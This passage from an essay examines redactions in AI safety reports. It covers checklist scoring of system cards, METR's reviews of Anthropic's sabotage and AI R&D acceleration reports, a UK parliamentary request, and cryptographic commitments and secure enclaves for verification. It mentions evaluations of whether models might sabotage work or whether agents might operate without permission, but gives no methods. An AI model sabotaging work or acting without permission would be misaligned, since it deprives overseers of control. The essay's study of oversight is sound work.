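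The flu dispute also differed in who proposed the cuts. A committee with no commercial interest in the papers wanted to remove parts of them, and the researchers wanted to publish, so people who had read the full text opposed each proposed cut. When an AI company redacts its own report, nobody outside the company knows enough to object to a particular cut unless it shows the full version to an independent reader.

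## What do redactions cost readers, and can an outside reviewer make up for them?

Most people have to judge what readers lose to a redaction without seeing the full text. They can check a public report against a list of the facts it should contain, which shows what is missing but not whether it mattered. Comparing the public version with the full text is a better test, but very few people have been able to do it.

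### Counting what is missing

In *What Do Model Reports Say About Their ChemBio Benchmark Evaluations?*, Reed and colleagues (2025) used STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, as a checklist to score the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three gave an example question. All also described the conditions of elicitation poorly, but each included some useful details that the others left out.

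Those differences suggest that public safety doesn't explain all the gaps. If one developer can publish a certain kind of detail without harm, its rivals usually can too. Developers could also have published an example question with the dangerous parts removed, as STREAM allows. But STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these cards, so the scores describe common practice, not a failure to follow agreed rules. The research group Epoch AI also found missing detail when it reviewed biological-risk evaluations in 2025. There appear to be no published STREAM scores for 2026 system cards, so it is unclear whether reporting has improved.

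Redacting even a fact that would help nobody make a weapon, such as the number of questions on a test, can make a result impossible to interpret. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test where novices score 60%, and the developer says the model is therefore weaker than a novice. If the test had 480 questions, the margin of error on the model's score is about 4.5 percentage points either way, and the claim is sound. If it had 48, the margin is about 14 points, and the model may be as good as the novices. A reader who doesn't know the number of questions can't tell whether the claim is sound.

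### Four tests for a redaction

A checklist can't show whether a marked redaction was justified. For that, somebody has to read the hidden text. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. They judged the redactions by four criteria, which they had also used in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025):

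- Scope: the general nature and extent of what the company removed.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts weighed the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any hidden passage mattered to a substantive disagreement between METR and the company.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy asks outside reviewers to comment on the same four matters.

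Anthropic removed five passages and marked each with a footnote. It gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four and public safety for the fifth. METR accepted the label on those four, although one contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security reasons".

These corrections matter because most readers have only the labels to go on. Someone who sees "public safety" may imagine a recipe for harming strangers. "Operational security" suggests the passage is about the company's own defences, and the company might be able to publish it later, once engineers have changed them. A reader who knows the difference can ask for the text again in a year.

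On balance, METR thought that disclosing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, so readers of the public version missed little that was relevant to those conclusions.

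The four tests apply only to redacted text, however, so a company could pass all of them by leaving information out of a report instead of redacting it. Anthropic had told METR things in private correspondence that were not in the report, and METR did not review whether each of them belonged there. The problem was larger in METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated AI research. METR found no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked it to comment, but the report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and gave the public only summaries of their results. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to exclude the underlying evidence.

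### When the missing part is the evidence

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had a very different result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. The assessment took 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October.

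METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The public could read these conclusions but not most of the key evidence behind them.

Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts was to avoid helping its competitors, not to keep information from people who might build weapons. The episode shows how outside review works when a report is heavily redacted, but not how much a laboratory would have to hide in a report on biology.

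METR could not restore the evidence, but it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR said that the table, together with descriptions elsewhere in the text, covered every redaction that was important to its conclusions. The table is much more useful than a general notice at the front because readers can see which kinds of evidence support a conclusion, and a critic or a parliament can ask for a particular item. It helps less with the redactions that METR found hard to describe without revealing their contents.

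Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will keep speeding up. He read the public report as the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and thought the full case was stronger. He would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the report could not have been published otherwise. That is reasonable for a single report, but if every company expects readers to accept redactions on those terms, the public will never see much of the evidence.

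Readers lost more from the redactions because the evidence was ambiguous. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. An honest reviewer can simply report a clear measurement, but when experts interpret the hidden evidence differently, readers lose the chance to form their own view. They also can't tell whether METR's estimate would have survived a challenge from someone with different assumptions.

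The November assessment therefore fell short of the standard Cotra had set in September, that readers should be able to form their own views of the evidence. Her example of a better result is METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra still told careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

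### One estimate in two versions

METR's companion review, which compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, shows how a small difference in wording can keep information from readers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

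The public sentence described the central estimate fairly but left out the uncertainty. A reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was confident, when it thought the speed-up might already have passed two times. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

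Readers of the public version could not have found this by studying the gaps, because the sentence seems complete. The same thing can happen whenever a developer replaces a sensitive passage with a summary, even if its writer doesn't mean to mislead. An outside reviewer with both versions is well placed to notice. In this case the review corrected the impression, but it appeared in November, about three months after the report.

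### A request from Parliament

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, sent Anthropic a letter on 27 November 2026 requesting the unredacted text of METR's report by 4 December. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), the company could instead explain each redaction separately.

Anthropic did neither. When White refused the request on 4 December, she gave the same commercial reason for every redaction. She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and was still assessing the trade-off between secrecy and letting others verify METR's work.

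Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions is useful evidence, because the company had seen everything and had reasons to dispute an alarming result. But it isn't conclusive, since a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was that November, might also like investors to hear that its research is accelerating.

Byrne asked instead for a confidential copy by 11 December, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but arguing that it could still be shown privately to a committee of Parliament. This is a strong reply to the reason Anthropic gave, because rivals can't copy material they don't see, and the company had already let one outside organisation read it. Anthropic could still object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians are less used to guarding technical secrets than METR is. The committee could reduce that risk by sending one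 expert adviser to read the text at Anthropic's office.

Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and use a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents. Unlike an evaluator, a legislature that can compel disclosure doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company to see the next report.

### What a reviewer's word is worth

An attestation shows that someone outside the company has read the redacted material and is willing to say something specific about it publicly. The most useful thing a reviewer can say is whether that material affected the conclusion. METR has made such statements about several reports.

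METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study published in May 2026, looked at whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. It opens by stating that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 the year before, Sato listed what the public version lacked: the reasoning extracts, details of an "assurance checklist", and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI.

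| Document | How much the hidden material mattered to METR's conclusions |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 (Sato's comment) | Not at all |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Not much |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Not at all, except where noted |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | A great deal |

The last row makes the others more believable because it shows that METR will say so when redactions are important. If a reviewer always said that the redactions were unimportant, readers would learn nothing from hearing it.

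Readers should still check what the reviewer's contract allowed. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. Without these two modest rights, METR might have had to publish a thin report that looked complete.

The terms were looser in September 2026, when METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. Readers can't see what Anthropic changed. METR's approval means it could accept every sentence, but it might have wanted to include others.

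The same summary shows how much an evaluator may depend on the company for its facts. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic (including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member) and on what it knew of earlier models. It had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. METR disclosed all of this. An evaluator working this way can catch a company drawing the wrong conclusion from its data, but is much less likely to notice if the data are wrong.

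Sometimes a company can also avoid the attestation altogether. *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of the Frontier Risk Report, describes a stage in which the companies reviewed METR's claims and could redact them. Until publication, any company could also have left silently, and METR would have treated it as if it had never taken part. METR may have needed this term to persuade four competitors to share their best internal models. But under this term, such a report can cover only companies that are willing to have its findings published, and readers can't tell whether any company dropped out.

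### Dependence on access

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund it, but that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its evaluations and other research. In October, Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work depends on that company to some extent, even if the company doesn't pay it.

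Evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access, but METR's November reports are evidence against this. METR criticised the wording of the August report, disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted, and said the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. Still, outsiders can see only the criticisms an evaluator decided to publish.

A company can also choose who reviews it. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Anthropic was giving METR extensive access to internal data during the same weeks. It may have had good reasons for treating the two differently, but an attestation is more convincing when the company couldn't have picked a different reviewer or gone without one.

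Confidentiality also limits review inside an evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to "internally siloed", which apply to companies' information and to matters such as funding and relationships with laboratories. Limiting who knows what makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to challenge conclusions drawn from the most sensitive evidence, which are the ones readers most need somebody to check.

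Even a fully independent reviewer can do little to verify a vague claim. Cotra argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are mostly too general to confirm or refute, and that no company has made a set of public claims covering all the important questions. She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence than certify existing statements. Results of dangerous-capability tests are somewhat easier to vouch for, because a reviewer can check that a model scored 62%, that the graders were competent, and that a redacted answer matches the length given on its label.

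Anthropic wrote in October that it was having evaluators "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks of its models. Three weeks later, METR could share its conclusions but little of the key evidence. An outside reviewer can make up for hidden evidence on a narrow question, such as whether a redaction is honestly labelled, but not on how to interpret evidence that experts find ambiguous, because another expert's opinion can't replace the evidence itself.

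### Fixing the hidden text for later

Cryptographic commitments can replace some of the trust that attestation requires. They let a developer keep a passage secret now and prove later that it has not altered the passage.

The developer puts the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different number. If m is the withheld text and r is a long random key, the developer publishes

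c = H(r, m)

and keeps r and m secret. When the reason for secrecy has passed, it releases both, and anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the result is c. To cheat, the developer would need two different texts with the same fingerprint. With a sound hash function that produces 256 bits, finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

Without the random key, a reader with a short list of candidates for the withheld text could calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one matched. If the text were a risk rating of either "low" or "high", two calculations would reveal it, and the commitment would leak more than a well-made black bar. A developer should also commit to each passage separately, with a different key for each, so that it can release one passage while keeping the rest secret.

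Anthropic used commitments in 2026 for unpatched software flaws. Commitments suit these flaws because a description would help attackers if published too early, but can be released once the flaw is patched. Readers can then confirm that the company had the description on the date it claimed. Commitments also suit trade secrets, because most of them lose their value within a few years. They are less useful for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous, because there may never be a safe time to release it, and the public can't check a commitment that is never opened.

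A commitment could still help with a text that only a few people may read. Suppose METR had published the fingerprint of its full November assessment. If Anthropic later gave the parliamentary committee a confidential copy and the key, the committee could check for itself that the copy was the text METR had written. A developer could also use a commitment to lock in its disclosure rules before running a test.

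But a commitment shows only that a text hasn't changed. The text may be false or incomplete, and the developer may have had no good reason to withhold it. A company could commit to meaningless text, and nobody would know until it released the key, which it might refuse to do or claim to have lost. A reviewer can partly solve this problem by confirming that the fingerprint matches the document it read, so commitments work best alongside attestation.

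### Testing in a secure environment

A company can also let evaluators work on sensitive material without letting it leave. In the simplest arrangement, they sit at the company's computers, read whatever they need and take away only notes the company has approved. Anthropic described the access it had begun giving METR in October as "employee-like". This arrangement protects trade secrets and hazardous transcripts from theft better than sending copies would, but the company still controls what comes out.

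A more elaborate version protects both sides. An evaluator may not want the developer to see its test questions, in case they end up in the training data, and the developer won't hand over its model. The two can put the questions and the model into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. The enclave runs a program that both sides have inspected and releases only the results they agreed to release. It also produces a signed record of which program ran, so neither side can secretly run a different one.

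The weak point is the choice of which results the enclave may release. A single overall score reveals little dangerous material, but the evaluator may not be able to tell from it that the model misunderstood half the questions. Releasing the full answers would let the evaluator check them, but it would also let the dangerous material out of the enclave. The evaluator also can't easily follow up on something odd, since any new question requires a new program that both sides accept. Researchers have found flaws in secure hardware, so developers may hesitate to trust it with a model worth billions.

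A secure test also does not show that the company released the same system. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly test whether the final configuration of its safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and noted that companies do not have to listen to the institute. The institute could detect a substitution by comparing a fingerprint of the tested model and its safeguards with one of the released version. It would still need enough time to test the final version, and OpenAI would have to agree to wait.
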